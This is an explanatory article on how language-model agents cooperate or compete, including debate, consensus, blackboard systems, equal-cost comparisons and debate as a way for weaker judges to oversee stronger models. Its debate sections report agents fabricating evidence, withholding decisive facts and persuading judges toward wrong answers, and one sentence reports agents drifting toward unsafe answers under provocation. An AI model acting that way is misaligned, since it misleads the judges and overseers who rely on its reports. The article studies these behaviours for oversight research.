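# Competition, knowledge sharing and hybrid communication among cooperating language-model agents

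## Competition, agreement and knowledge sharing among language-model agents

Several language models can work on one problem together by exchanging messages before settling on an answer. Such groups write software, check facts and look for errors in the output of other models. A designer can have the models argue for opposite answers, compare answers until they match, share what each has found, or mix these approaches. Each choice changes what the models write to one another, and so what information reaches the final answer.

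### Agents, rounds and judges

In this setting, an agent is a language model that runs with its own instructions and its own context (the text it can currently read) and can send and receive messages. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a "harness", the ordinary program code that builds each prompt, processes the answer, calls tools and tracks the state. Two agents running on the same model can therefore differ because their harnesses supply different instructions or documents.

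A message round is one cycle in which the agents read each other's latest messages and write new ones. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a simple form of it. Each agent first answers alone. The harness then pastes the other agents' answers into each agent's context and asks for an updated response. In the paper's worked example, two agents count the gems in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent starts at 225 gems, the other at 595. After one exchange, the first agent corrects its count of rubies but still miscounts the emeralds, and moves to 560. After a second exchange, it accepts 595, the correct total (175 + 140 + 280).

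A judge is the model or person that reads the exchange and turns it into a single answer. In the experiments in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025), the judge is a language model that receives the problem, the two candidate answers and the transcript. The harness compares every quotation in the transcript with the original text and marks it as verified or unverified, so that the judge can discount invented evidence. Groups without a judge can vote or stop once everyone agrees.

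The main reason to put several models on one question is that they make different mistakes. Chen and colleagues measured this on RealMistake, a benchmark in which models look for errors in other models' responses. They calculated how many mistakes would remain if a perfect arbiter always sided with whichever of two models was correct. Mistakes would fall by 18 to 77 per cent compared with the better model alone, depending on the pair and the task, and models from different companies tended to complement each other best. These figures are upper limits, since a perfect arbiter already knows which model is right. Pairing copies of the same model is less useful. When both debaters ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, the pair did worse on average than GPT-4o-mini alone.

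Another motive for using several agents is specialisation, which Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024) stress in their survey *Large Language Model based Multi-Agents*. For example, one agent can play the programmer and another the tester. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2024) add in *Professional Agents* that a group can survive the failure of one member, but they report no experiment that tests this.

### Who talks to whom, and to what end

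A communication structure has two parts that people often treat as one. The topology determines who sends messages to whom, and the aim is what the designer instructs each agent to achieve by sending them.

*Beyond Self-Talk*, a survey by Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), classifies systems separately by architecture (a flat network of equals, a hierarchy, teams, a simulated society, or a mix of these) and by goal (cooperation, competition, or both). Its table lists flat networks under all three goals, so the fact that two agents can write to each other freely doesn't show whether they are rivals.

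Du and colleagues changed a few words of the debate prompt while keeping the connections between agents fixed. In one version, agents gave an updated response "based off the opinion of other agents"; in the other, they used those opinions "as additional advice". With the second wording, agents kept their own answers for longer, the debates ran longer, and the final solutions were better. Agents were rather agreeable by default, which Du and colleagues tentatively attributed to the models' training on human feedback.

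Older multi-agent systems made the purpose of a message explicit. Yan and colleagues recall that these systems' communication languages had fixed message types such as inform, request and propose. Language-model agents write free text, so the purpose usually comes from the prompt instead. A designer can train an agent to win by rewarding it whenever it does, but most of the agents discussed here only have an instruction to win in their prompt, and how far they follow it depends on the model.

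### Four structures and one maths problem

Suppose someone asks a model for a word problem that is set in a bakery, has a whole-number answer and involves a percentage discount. The model writes, "A baker sells 12 loaves at 3 euros each and 8 cakes at 10 euros each. How much money does the baker take?" Two agents must decide whether this response contains an error. Agent A solves the problem, gets 116 euros and concludes that there is no error. Agent B checks the requirements and correctly identifies an error, because the discount is missing. This example is invented, but RealMistake contains real cases of the same task. It includes 140 maths problems that GPT-4 wrote to given requirements, and 57 per cent of them break an instruction.

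In a competitive structure, agents hold opposing positions and each tries to make its own position win. Chen and colleagues define each agent's payoff as the probability that the judge's answer matches that agent's answer. Neither payoff includes the true answer, and because the two agents' answers differ, one agent gains what the other loses.

The consensus-seeking structure also lacks it. The two agents show each other their answers and revise them towards agreement, and both have the same payoff, the probability that their answers match.

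In a knowledge-sharing structure, agents pass on facts, evidence or findings and have no stake in whose answer wins. The nearest formal counterpart is a payoff that Chen and colleagues define for truth-seeking agents, I(Y; m | X, M). It is the mutual information between the true answer Y and a new message m, given the agents' starting material X and all earlier messages M, so it measures how much the message reduces uncertainty about the answer. A message that only repeats an earlier point has zero payoff, as does one that is true but irrelevant. No harness can compute this payoff while the agents are working, because it depends on the answer they are looking for, so a designer can only approximate it with instructions such as "add what is missing".

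Hybrid structures combine a shared aim or shared knowledge with criticism, opposition or selection. Chen and colleagues' protocol is a hybrid, although they call it collaborative. Each debater still gets an answer to defend, but the prompt describes the task as "collaborative truth-seeking with adversarial robustness". A debater must name two to four decisive tests, run them against both sides and quote the requirements. It must also state the opponent's strongest correct point, admit one way its own argument might fail, and give a confidence between 0 and 1. If the two agents agree at the outset, they do not debate.

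| Structure | What agent A writes | What agent B writes | What ends the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | The best case for "no error": the sum works, the setting is right, the discount was a minor detail | The best case for "error", with no mention that A's arithmetic is correct | A judge picks a winner |
| Consensus-seeking | An updated answer after reading B's | An updated answer after reading A's | The answers match, or the rounds run out |
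| Knowledge-sharing | "The answer is 116, a whole number" | "The list asks for a percentage discount and the text has none" | A reader, or any agent, draws the conclusion |
| Hybrid | A defence of "no error" that records a failed test on the discount | A defence of "error" that accepts A's arithmetic | A judge weighs both messages |

B holds the decisive fact in every row, but what happens to that fact depends on the version. In the competitive version, B has good reason to emphasize it when defending "error". If the designer assigns sides at random, B may have to defend "no error", and then the only agent that noticed the missing discount has a reason not to mention it. In the consensus-seeking version, A may accept B's view, or B may defer to a page of correct arithmetic, and both outcomes count as agreement. In the knowledge-sharing version, B shares the fact, but no agent is assigned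 to challenge it if it is mistaken.

Real transcripts show some of these tendencies. Chen and colleagues rated theirs against a rubric and mostly found fabricated evidence and overconfident claims in the competitive debates, and near-verbatim repetition in the consensus-seeking ones. They compare this to the distinction, in the study of human argument, between persuasion dialogues, where each party argues for its own thesis, and inquiry dialogues, where the parties try together to establish whether something is true.

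When several models exchange arguments before giving an answer, the process is usually called "multi-agent debate". The term covers both competitive and consensus-seeking exchanges, and surveys differ on whether it counts as cooperation. A report that "debate" helped or failed therefore means little unless we know whether the agents were competing or seeking consensus.

### Where the structures came from

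Knowledge sharing is the oldest of these ideas. *The Blackboard Model of Problem Solving and the Evolution of Blackboard Architectures* (Nii, 1986) traces it to Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding program developed between 1971 and 1976. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues) describes a set of independent programs, each with one kind of expertise, such as classifying sounds, recognising words or parsing phrases. The programs communicated only by writing hypotheses, each with a credibility rating, to a shared database called the blackboard, where a new entry could trigger another program. If the system could not tell "till" from "tell", it kept both hypotheses until evidence from other levels favoured one. The hypotheses competed in this way, but the programs gained nothing if theirs were chosen.

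The competitive structure began as a proposal for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two agents see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides who won. Each agent trains to maximise its chance of winning. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which the paper treats as an empirical matter that may hold in some settings and fail in others. The paper also draws an analogy with complexity theory, in which a judge limited to quick checks can verify a proposed answer only for problems in the class NP, whereas with perfect play on both sides the same judge could settle any problem in PSPACE, a class generally believed to be larger, whose problems can be solved with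 a modest amount of memory.

In Irving and colleagues' example, Alice and Bob debate where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. If Alice had instead changed her answer to Hawaii, she would have lost, because Bali was already a sufficient reply to Alaska. The rule keeps the debate to a single line of argument that a human can follow. It also penalises agents for changing their minds, which they must be able to do in the consensus-seeking structure. Irving and colleagues meant the debate for training, and note that once the agents have learned to play well, they can simply give their answers.

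In 2023, Du and colleagues used the word "debate" for a different method. They had already-trained models revise their answers after reading one another's, with no further training and no judge. They cited *The Society of Mind* as their inspiration and aimed to improve answers to arithmetic, chess and factual questions.

Language-model systems have revived the blackboard architecture. In *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (Han and Zhang, 2025), agents communicate through a shared space that all of them can read, and a language model serving as the control unit chooses who acts next. One agent criticises what is on the board, and another looks for contradictions and sends the agents concerned to a private space to debate them. The system is therefore a hybrid of shared and private communication. *ARIADNE* (2026) applies a blackboard to competitive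 programming.

### What a designer has to settle

The first question is whether the task needs a group. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, a competitive or hybrid debate between two agents used roughly 11,000 to 13,000 tokens per item, which would be enough for one model to make many attempts. A group can also do better than its average member (weak synergy) but worse than its best one, in which case it would have been simpler to use the best member alone.

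If a group seems worthwhile, the designer needs to know which agent has which information. In the bakery example, both agents had the full list of requirements and A overlooked one, which a second look or a critic could have fixed. If only B had received the list, A could not have found the missing discount by rethinking, and the answer would have depended on B passing it on.

The choice of whether to tell agents to win or to agree comes after this, because it depends on how information is distributed among them. When individual agents hold facts that the others lack, an instruction to win gives some of them a reason to withhold those facts, and an instruction to agree lets the others outweigh them. Criticism can help more when all the agents have the same information and the doubt is about reasoning.

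Proposals differ on how to make the final decision. Han and Zhang let a "decider" agent answer when it finds enough information on the board, and otherwise take the answer most similar to all the others. Irving and colleagues want a human to decide. Chen and colleagues use one of the two debating models as the judge, and the choice of judge mattered a great deal under their competitive protocol. With GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 as debaters, the average score for catching errors was 56 out of 100 when GPT-4o-mini judged and 80 when Llama did. Under their hybrid protocol, the score was 86 with either judge.

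## Testing whether a group beats one agent at the same cost

A group of agents makes more model calls than one agent answering once, and extra calls tend to raise scores even when the agents exchange no messages. A three-agent debate therefore differs from a single answer in both communication and amount of computation. Much of the disagreement over whether groups work arises because people compare them with different baselines.

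### One team, five reference scores

Suppose three agents running on different models take a test of 100 questions. Working alone, they answer 70, 60 and 50 correctly. They then discuss every question as a team and get 72 right.

A team shows weak synergy if it beats its members' average score, and strong synergy if it matches or beats its best member. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, take this standard from organisational psychology, where researchers apply it to human teams. The invented team, whose members average 60 and whose best member scored 70, shows both weak and strong synergy.

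The remaining reference scores don't require the members to discuss anything. In a majority vote, the harness takes the most frequent of the answers that the members gave alone. Here the vote scores 68, less than the best member, because two weaker members can outvote a stronger one. For the equal-cost baseline, the best member answers each question as many times as the team made calls, and the harness takes its most frequent answer, a method called self-consistency. This scores 74. The at-least-one-correct score counts the questions that at least one member got right alone, which is 88. It assumes someone who always knows which member to believe, like the perfect arbiter in Chen and colleagues' analysis of error-spotting.

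Pappu and colleagues express the distance between a team and a reference as the relative synergy gap:

relative synergy gap = (reference score − team score) / reference score

The gap is zero when the team matches the reference, positive when the team does worse, and negative when it does better.

| Reference | Score | Gap for a team scoring 72 |
|---|---|---|
| Members' average | 60 | −20.0% |
| Majority vote | 68 | −5.9% |
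| Best member | 70 | −2.9% |
| Equal-cost baseline | 74 | 2.7% |
| At-least-one-correct score | 88 | 18.2% |

The team's designer could correctly report a 20 per cent gain, while a critic could correctly report an 18.2 per cent shortfall. The equal-cost row matters most to someone deciding what to run, because the best member alone scores 74 at the same cost.

The scores also show where discussion could have helped. If the vote is right exactly when at least two members are, then all three members were right on 24 questions, two on 44, one on 20 and none on 12. The team answered four more questions correctly than the vote did. It may have corrected four of the 20 questions that only one member got right and lost none that the majority had right, or it may equally have corrected 12 and lost eight. The total is the same, but in the second case discussion does damage that a better stopping rule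 might prevent, so an evaluator should count corrections and losses separately.

A test of 100 questions is also too small to establish either the two-point lead over the best member or the two-point deficit against the equal-cost baseline, because a score of 72 has a standard error of about 4.5 points. An evaluator would need more questions and would benefit from comparing the two systems question by question.

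### Which best member?

Published gaps depend just as much on the reference score. Pappu and colleagues formed teams of four different models, had each member answer alone, let them talk for four rounds and then took a majority vote. They used 100 questions from each of five benchmarks and reported gaps of 6.3 to 41.1 per cent, measured against the at-least-one-correct score. The table below adds the gap against the single model that did best on the whole benchmark, calculated from the same results.

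| Benchmark | Team | Best model | At least one correct | Gap to best model | Gap to at least one correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (many subjects) | 86.0 | 86.5 | 91.8 | 0.6% | 6.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science) | 76.0 | 78.0 | 88.8 | 2.6% | 14.4% |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 51.0 | 52.0 | 62.3 | 1.9% | 18.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 28.0 | 29.0 | 47.5 | 3.4% | 41.1% |
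| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 63.0 | 73.5 | 79.0 | 14.3% | 20.3% |

Pappu and colleagues describe the larger figures as a shortfall against the team's "best member", but this member changes from question to question, and nobody could pick it in advance. The teams scored within two points of one fixed model on four benchmarks, a difference too small to distinguish from a tie with 100 questions. They did clearly worse than that model only on MATH-500. The study's other tasks, in which one agent held an expert's solution, give stronger evidence that discussion dilutes expertise.

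Lucky guesses also raise the at-least-one-correct score. If four agents guess at random on a question with four options, at least one will be correct 68 per cent of the time, but discussion cannot reveal which guess is right. On multiple-choice tests, discussion therefore cannot close the whole gap. This is less of a problem on SimpleQA, where agents write short answers instead of choosing from options.

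A plain vote, by contrast, can be too weak a baseline. In the same experiments, majority voting without discussion scored below the discussing team on all five benchmarks, including 14 against 28 on Humanity's Last Exam. When members differ widely in ability, a vote gives the weak ones too much weight. The discussing team also made many more calls, so we can't tell from its lead over the vote how one strong model would have done with the same number of calls.

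### Synergy as information that nobody holds alone

In information theory, synergy instead means information about an outcome that several sources carry only jointly. Suppose agent A reads a dispatch note and agent B reads a delivery note. Each note names either the north or the south warehouse, with even odds and independently of the other, and the question is whether the notes disagree. Either note alone leaves the odds even, but the two together give the answer. That answer is the exclusive-or of the notes, which is "yes" when exactly one of them names the north warehouse.

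Mutual information puts numbers on this. With Y for the answer, I(A; Y) = 0, I(B; Y) = 0 and I(A, B; Y) = 1 bit. Partial information decomposition splits the joint figure into four parts:

I(A, B; Y) = redundant + unique to A + unique to B + synergistic

Redundant information is available from either source, and unique information from only one. The information A alone provides about the answer is the redundant part plus A's unique part. That sum is zero here, so both parts are zero. The same is true for B, so the whole bit must be synergistic. The bit would have been redundant if both agents had held a copy of the answer, and unique to A if only A had held it.

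The example gives no reason to use two agents if one agent can read both notes. The synergy is between the notes, and a single agent would combine them without sending a message. A group is necessary only when one agent can't read both notes, for example because of access rights or the length of the documents.

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, used this kind of analysis to ask when a set of agents behaves as more than a collection of individuals. Ten GPT-4.1 agents each proposed a whole number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not see one another's guesses and did not know how many others there were. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten react the same way, the total swings back and forth around the target, so the group does better when some agents change their guesses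 and others keep theirs.

Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three prompts. A plain prompt gave the rules, a persona prompt added an invented character for each agent, and the last version combined personas with an instruction to think about what other agents might do. One of the tests computed

S = I(V now; V next) − the sum over agents of I(X now; V next)

where V is the group's error and X is one agent's guess. A positive S means that the group's current error predicts its next error better than the separate predictions from the individual guesses do when added up. Riedl compared the result with shuffled data, since small samples can produce positive values by accident.

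After correction for this bias, the scores were above zero under all three prompts. This evidence comes from pooling many groups. Only about 3.5 per cent of individual groups passed a test at the 5 per cent level, no more than expected by chance. Agents told to think about the others took up steadier and more distinct roles, and sets of three agents jointly predicted the group's next error only under this prompt.

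However, success rates did not differ significantly between the prompts. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success alone, but groups with both did better, and each raised the benefit of the other by 27 per cent on the log-odds scale. Riedl interprets this to mean that agents need to share a goal while contributing different things. Riedl also tested whether the instruction to think about others improved results by raising synergy, but the effect narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053).

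Riedl says the experiment was not meant to show that a group beats one agent. A single agent that could propose the total itself would find the target by halving the range after each reply. In preliminary runs, each additional group member cut the odds of success by about 8 per cent.

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, argue that all claims of emergence should be tested with this method. Researchers often call a group "emergent" or "more than the sum of its parts" because it outscored its members. Riedl and Rosas want them to use such terms only if the group carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. This rule would make the claims testable and expose cases in which copies of a model merely repeat one another. Riedl and Rosas also object that comparisons with a solo baseline leave out tasks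 that no single participant can do alone.

Their proposal has practical drawbacks, many of which they acknowledge. The equation above has more unknowns than measurements, so an analyst must choose a definition for one unknown. A common choice sets redundancy equal to the smaller of I(A; Y) and I(B; Y). Suppose the question instead asks the agents to name both warehouses. Each agent supplies one of the two bits and their information doesn't overlap, but this definition counts one bit as redundant and, to balance the equation, another as synergistic. Riedl and Rosas warn that the definition may not suit every kind of data, and that some of the requirements behind the alternatives contradict one another. With six or more sources, the full decomposition becomes intractable, so analysts often work with pairs and miss anything that appears only in larger sets of agents.

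Information decomposition can help explain how a group coordinates, and it is a reasonable condition for using the word "emergence". It can't replace comparing the group with one agent at the same cost, because a group can carry plenty of synergistic information and still do worse than that agent.

### Debate against repeated sampling

Early reports on debate were favourable partly because the baseline was weak. *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested five debate methods, including that of Du and colleagues, with four models on nine benchmarks of general knowledge, maths and programming. It adjusted the methods to use about six calls per question. With GPT-4o-mini, debate beat a direct request for the answer in 34 of 45 comparisons, which agrees with the earlier literature.

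The advantage mostly disappeared when a single agent received the instruction "Let's think step by step". Each debate method was significantly better than this one-call baseline in at most 20 per cent of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. Self-consistency did better than the baseline. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, GPT-4o-mini scored 80.7 when it reasoned step by step, 82.1 with self-consistency and 74.7 with Du and colleagues' debate. That debate method did beat self-consistency on the MATH benchmark, scoring 75.4 against 74.0. A method called AgentVerse scored highest on the programming test HumanEval, but its agents could run the code and read the results, which the single agent could not do.

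Zhang and colleagues then checked whether bad settings explained their results. Going from two rounds to four, or from three agents to nine, rarely changed the outcome. They also counted how many wrong answers each method corrected and how many right answers it spoiled. Three of the methods corrected many errors and introduced many new ones, while the two more cautious methods did less of both. Zhang and colleagues note that Smit and others had found in 2024, mainly on medical questions, that debate did not reliably beat other ways of combining several answers.

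A tighter comparison comes from Yang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multi-Agent Debate as Test-Time Scaling*. They allowed every method at most 16 generated answers per problem. Self-consistency drew 16 independent samples and took a vote. Debate divided the same number between agents and rounds: two agents for eight rounds, four for four, or eight for two. All agents in a debate ran on the same model. These are the percentages correct on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems:

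| Model | Self-consistency | 2 agents, 8 rounds | 4 agents, 4 rounds | 8 agents, 2 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.5 | 51.5 | 52.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 72.1 | 69.2 | 71.3 | 72.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.3 | 76.0 | 78.1 | 80.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 83.1 | 78.3 | 80.8 | 82.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.4 | 77.2 | 77.4 | 78.8 |
| GPT-4o | 79.8 | 77.2 | 79.0 | 79.2 |

Self-consistency wins in five of the six rows. In every row, debate improves with more agents and fewer rounds, which make it more like independent sampling followed by a vote. This suggests that most of the benefit comes from the samples and little from the discussion, which fits a theory that discussion, on average, adds nothing to a vote.

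Debate compared better with self-consistency on harder problems, though not for every model. On problems from AIME, a difficult American maths competition, the smallest model scored 2.2 per cent with self-consistency and 4.4 per cent with debate. This is a small gain of between one and two problems, as Yang and colleagues used two years of the competition, containing 60 problems in total. The 3B model rose from 8.9 to 11.1 per cent with four agents, while GPT-4o fell from 16.7 to 13.3. Yang and colleagues suggest that when a problem is very hard for a model, its samples give many different answers and the right one appears too rarely to win a vote. Agents that read one another's work may still recognise it. When only one of four copies of the 3B model started a debate with the correct answer, the group finished with the correct answer 64 per cent of the time.

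The costs in this comparison are only roughly equal. Yang and colleagues count generated answers, but a debating agent also has to read the other agents' answers in each round, and that input costs money too. Their debates did save some money by stopping early once all agents agreed. Zhang and colleagues also looked at token use. Self-consistency improved steadily with a larger token budget, while the debate methods either didn't improve reliably or improved but still did worse than self-consistency.

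These results do not cover every form of discussion. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 studies and found that a debate involves roughly a dozen interacting design decisions, many of which researchers leave unstated. In most designs, every agent reads every other agent's full answer and the group finishes with a vote, more from convention than because anyone had compared the options. The negative findings apply best to that common design, so other designs, such as Chen and colleagues' hybrid protocol, need their own equal-cost tests.

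### One strong model or several different ones

Copies of one model tend to repeat its mistakes, so Zhang and colleagues mixed two models, choosing at random between GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B each time an agent wrote a message. With Du and colleagues' debate method, the mixed group averaged 76.7 over nine benchmarks, compared with 74.3 when all agents used GPT-4o-mini and 69.9 when all used Llama. Much of the gain came from questions that only one of the two models could solve when debating its own copies.

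Zhang and colleagues stress that the mixed debate beat the average of the two models reasoning alone, which was 72.5. This is weak synergy, because GPT-4o-mini reasoning alone, with one call per question, averaged 77.0 on the same nine benchmarks in their results. Mixing models improved the debate, but not enough to beat the better model working alone.

Yang and colleagues saw a similar pattern on MATH500 when they combined Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The mixed teams generally scored above the two weaker models and below Qwen, the strongest. They argue that the strongest model can usually solve any maths problem the weaker ones can, so the others add little. When users tried to provoke harmful responses, however, copies of one model often drifted towards the unsafe but helpful answer as they revised, whereas agents on different models tended to adopt one another's safe responses.

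Groups that never hold a discussion face the same choice between variety and quality. In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024), several models answer a request and another model, the aggregator, combines their answers into one. With six openly available models and three layers of this process, the method scored 65.1 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4-based grader compares responses with reference answers. The strongest of these models scored 51.3 per cent alone, so mixing models appears to help.

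In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested Self-MoA, a version in which all six answers come from the strongest model. Both Self-MoA and the mixture it was compared with had two layers, six answers and the same aggregator, so only the source of the answers differed. The mixture scored 59.1 and Self-MoA 65.7. The best single model scored 53.1 in these tests, and the weakest 25.4. The mixture therefore showed strong synergy but still lost to the equal-cost baseline, like the invented team above. Self-MoA also slightly outscored the original three-layer mixture, despite having one layer fewer.

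These six models may have been too unequal for a fair test of variety, so Li and colleagues also tried 13 mixtures of three models with separate strengths, in general knowledge, code and maths. On each benchmark, six answers from the specialist in that subject beat every mixture. On code, the specialist scored 50.8 and the best mixture 47.0, with the same aggregator. This comparison assumes that the designer knows which specialist suits the task. When Li and colleagues combined the three subjects into a single test, two mixtures beat Self-MoA, by 0.17 and 0.35 per cent.

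In more than 200 further experiments, Li and colleagues measured the average quality of the answers given to the aggregator and how much those answers differed. Quality and variety both helped, but quality mattered more, and the best results usually came from high quality with fairly low variety. A weaker model therefore helps only if it is right where the stronger one is wrong, often enough to make up for its own mistakes, and if the aggregator can identify those cases.

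### Tasks that favour a group

All these comparisons use questions that a model can answer in one go, but agents also do longer work with tools, such as repairing software. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran the main controlled experiment on such tasks in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*. They kept the task prompts, tools and computing budget constant and changed only the coordination structure and the model's capability. They tested 260 configurations across six benchmarks, five architectures and three model families.

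The most robust predictor of whether coordination would help was how well a single agent already did. Kim and colleagues identified a threshold of single-agent performance above which extra agents were unlikely to improve the result. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software problems, and Terminal-Bench, where agents work through a command line, and it correctly predicted the effect of coordination in 94 per cent of configurations. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how often groups helped on those benchmarks. If they rarely did, always predicting "no gain" would also score well.

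Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to choose among the architectures. It picked the best one in 87 per cent of the configurations not used to fit it, compared with about 20 per cent for a random choice among five. It was much worse at predicting the actual scores, explaining only about 37 per cent of their variation. Kim and colleagues therefore present the threshold as a practical rule for selecting a design, not a universal law. A designer can use it only after measuring how well one agent performs on the task.

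When a single agent already scores high, a group has fewer errors to correct but still uses tokens on messages. Under a fixed budget, the tokens an agent uses to read a colleague's report are unavailable for the task itself. Yang and colleagues' maths results are consistent with this, as their weakest model had the largest relative gain. The models in the question-answering studies were much less capable than the best models of late 2026, so a debate that helped one of them with a task may no longer be worth running on that task today.

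Even when there is room for improvement, a group may not help if the work has to be done in order. In *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, Kim and Liu (2026) discuss an earlier, 180-configuration version of the experiment and report that coordination greatly improved performance on tasks with parallel parts but reduced it on sequential ones. Checking forty references in a manuscript is parallel work, because no check depends on another. In a long derivation, each line depends on the one before, so a second agent must either wait or start from a guess.

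You can't always tell in advance which tasks will divide well. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* describes a test called CooperBench, in which Stanford researchers had pairs of coding agents share work, and the pairs did worse than one agent. Two programming jobs that look separate may involve the same function, and then each agent needs to know what the other has changed.

The benchmark results also show that a group's potential gain depends on how much its members' errors differ. On MMLU Pro, the at-least-one-correct score in Pappu and colleagues' experiments was only 5.3 points above the best model, so even a perfect discussion could have added little. On Humanity's Last Exam it was 18.5 points above, and the team's score rose from 28 to 36 when it was told which member had the most expertise on each question. Ordinary users don't have that information, but the result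 shows that different errors help most when something outside the conversation can identify the member who is right, such as a test that runs the code or a source that settles a fact.

A group is therefore most promising when one agent still fails often, the work splits into parts that agents can do at the same time, and the members fail on different questions. A designer can check this before building any discussion between agents by running each candidate model alone, counting the questions that only one of them solves, and giving the best one the group's full budget.

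## Setting agents against each other before a judge

In most of the equal-cost comparisons, agents revised their own answers after reading one another's. In a competitive debate, the debaters stick to their answers and a judge chooses between them. The debate should help the judge choose correctly even when the debaters know more or reason better than the judge. Evaluating it therefore requires two further baselines, the judge's accuracy without help and its accuracy after reading the debaters' material directly.

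### How a debate runs

Several later experiments adapted the procedure in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). The questions concern science-fiction stories of about 7,000 tokens, which the debaters can read but the judge can't. Suppose that in one story a captain turns a ship around, and the question is why.

1. The harness takes two candidate answers, "the fuel was running low" and "the crew was about to mutiny", and gives one to each debater.
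2. Each debater plans on a private scratchpad and writes an opening argument. Both write at the same time, so neither has seen the other's argument.
3. As in Chen and colleagues' debates, the harness marks every quotation as verified or unverified.
4. In the second round, each debater reads the opening arguments and attacks the other side's. In the third, it can also answer the attack on its own.
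5. The judge, whose instructions are to trust only verified quotations, reads the transcript and picks an answer.
6. If the judge is a language model, the harness swaps the positions of the two answers and asks again, because such judges often favour whichever answer comes first or second.

Khan and colleagues capped each argument at 150 words because model judges are also biased toward longer arguments, even weaker ones. In the main experiments, the debater model (GPT-4-Turbo, from 2023) wrote 16 versions of every argument, and a model standing in for the judge picked the most persuasive. Two debaters with three arguments each therefore needed 96 drafts per debate, a large number for a question with two options.

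A designer can change most of these settings. Human judges were more accurate than model judges under every protocol that Khan and colleagues tested, but they are slower and cost more. Human judges did equally well whether or not they could question the debaters, while model judges did worse when they could.

The designer must also decide whether debaters defend the answers they would choose themselves. When the harness assigns the sides, one debater often has to defend an answer it would not have given. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also studies "open debate", in which one debater defends the answer it would choose itself and the other argues against it. This is closer to ordinary use, where a model proposes an answer and someone wants it challenged.

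Designers must also decide whether a debater may concede. Khan and colleagues found that debaters arguing for the wrong answer often conceded, and revised the prompts to make this rarer. That makes sense in an experiment on persuasion. But a concession is one of the most informative messages a debater can send, so banning it loses useful information when the only goal is to find the right answer.

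### The case for competition

A single adviser can leave out whatever weakens its answer, and a judge who hasn't read the story won't know what to ask. A rival has a reason to find and point out the omission. The right answer should also be easier to defend. In the ship example, the debater arguing for mutiny can quote a sailor's complaint. The other debater can quote the captain reading the fuel gauge and show that the sailor complained only after the ship had turned. The judge then has to compare a few passages, which is much less work than reading the story.

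If this reasoning is correct, debaters should be more persuasive with the right answer than with the wrong one, and greater skill should not erase the difference. Khan and colleagues tested this with 20 debaters, built from four models by varying how many drafts each one wrote and whether it received criticism before revising. Debaters did better when they argued for the right answer. As their overall skill increased, this advantage grew and the judge became more accurate. But when a lone adviser argued for an assigned answer, greater persuasiveness made the judge less accurate.

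Kenton and colleagues also found that the right answer had an advantage with all five of their debaters. However, this advantage did not clearly grow with the debaters' skill, and stronger debaters improved the judge's accuracy only modestly.

### Debaters who can read what the judge cannot

Both studies compared debate with "consultancy", in which one adviser argues for an assigned answer, right half the time, and the judge asks questions. Khan and colleagues reported these percentages of correct verdicts:

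| What the judge had | Language-model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 48 | 60 |
| One adviser | 54 | 78 |
| A debate | 76 | 88 |
| The whole story | 93 | at least 89 |

The last figure for humans is an estimate from earlier data on the same collection of questions. The unaided model judge did no better than guessing, which would give 50 per cent. Debate closed about 60 per cent of the gap between that judge and one that had read the story.

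A further experiment with a model judge suggests that most of the gain came from the verified passages. Accuracy was lowest when debaters could only argue, higher when they could argue and quote, and highest when they could only quote. Free argument gave the debater with the wrong answer more room to mislead. Rivalry may still have helped by giving each side a reason to look for revealing passages. An agent with no side to defend might have found them too, but none of the protocols included one.

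Kenton and colleagues extended the comparison to nine sets of two-option questions, using 128 questions from each. In three sets, the debaters again had a text that the judge lacked. In the other six, which covered subjects such as maths, logic, general knowledge and images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The debaters were Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were four models of different strengths, though only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge the questions with images.

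When the text was hidden from the judges, all of them except the weakest, Gemma 7B, did better with debate than when answering unaided. All four judges did best when they were given the text. A designer who can give the judge the source should therefore try that first, and consider debate when the source is too long or is confidential.

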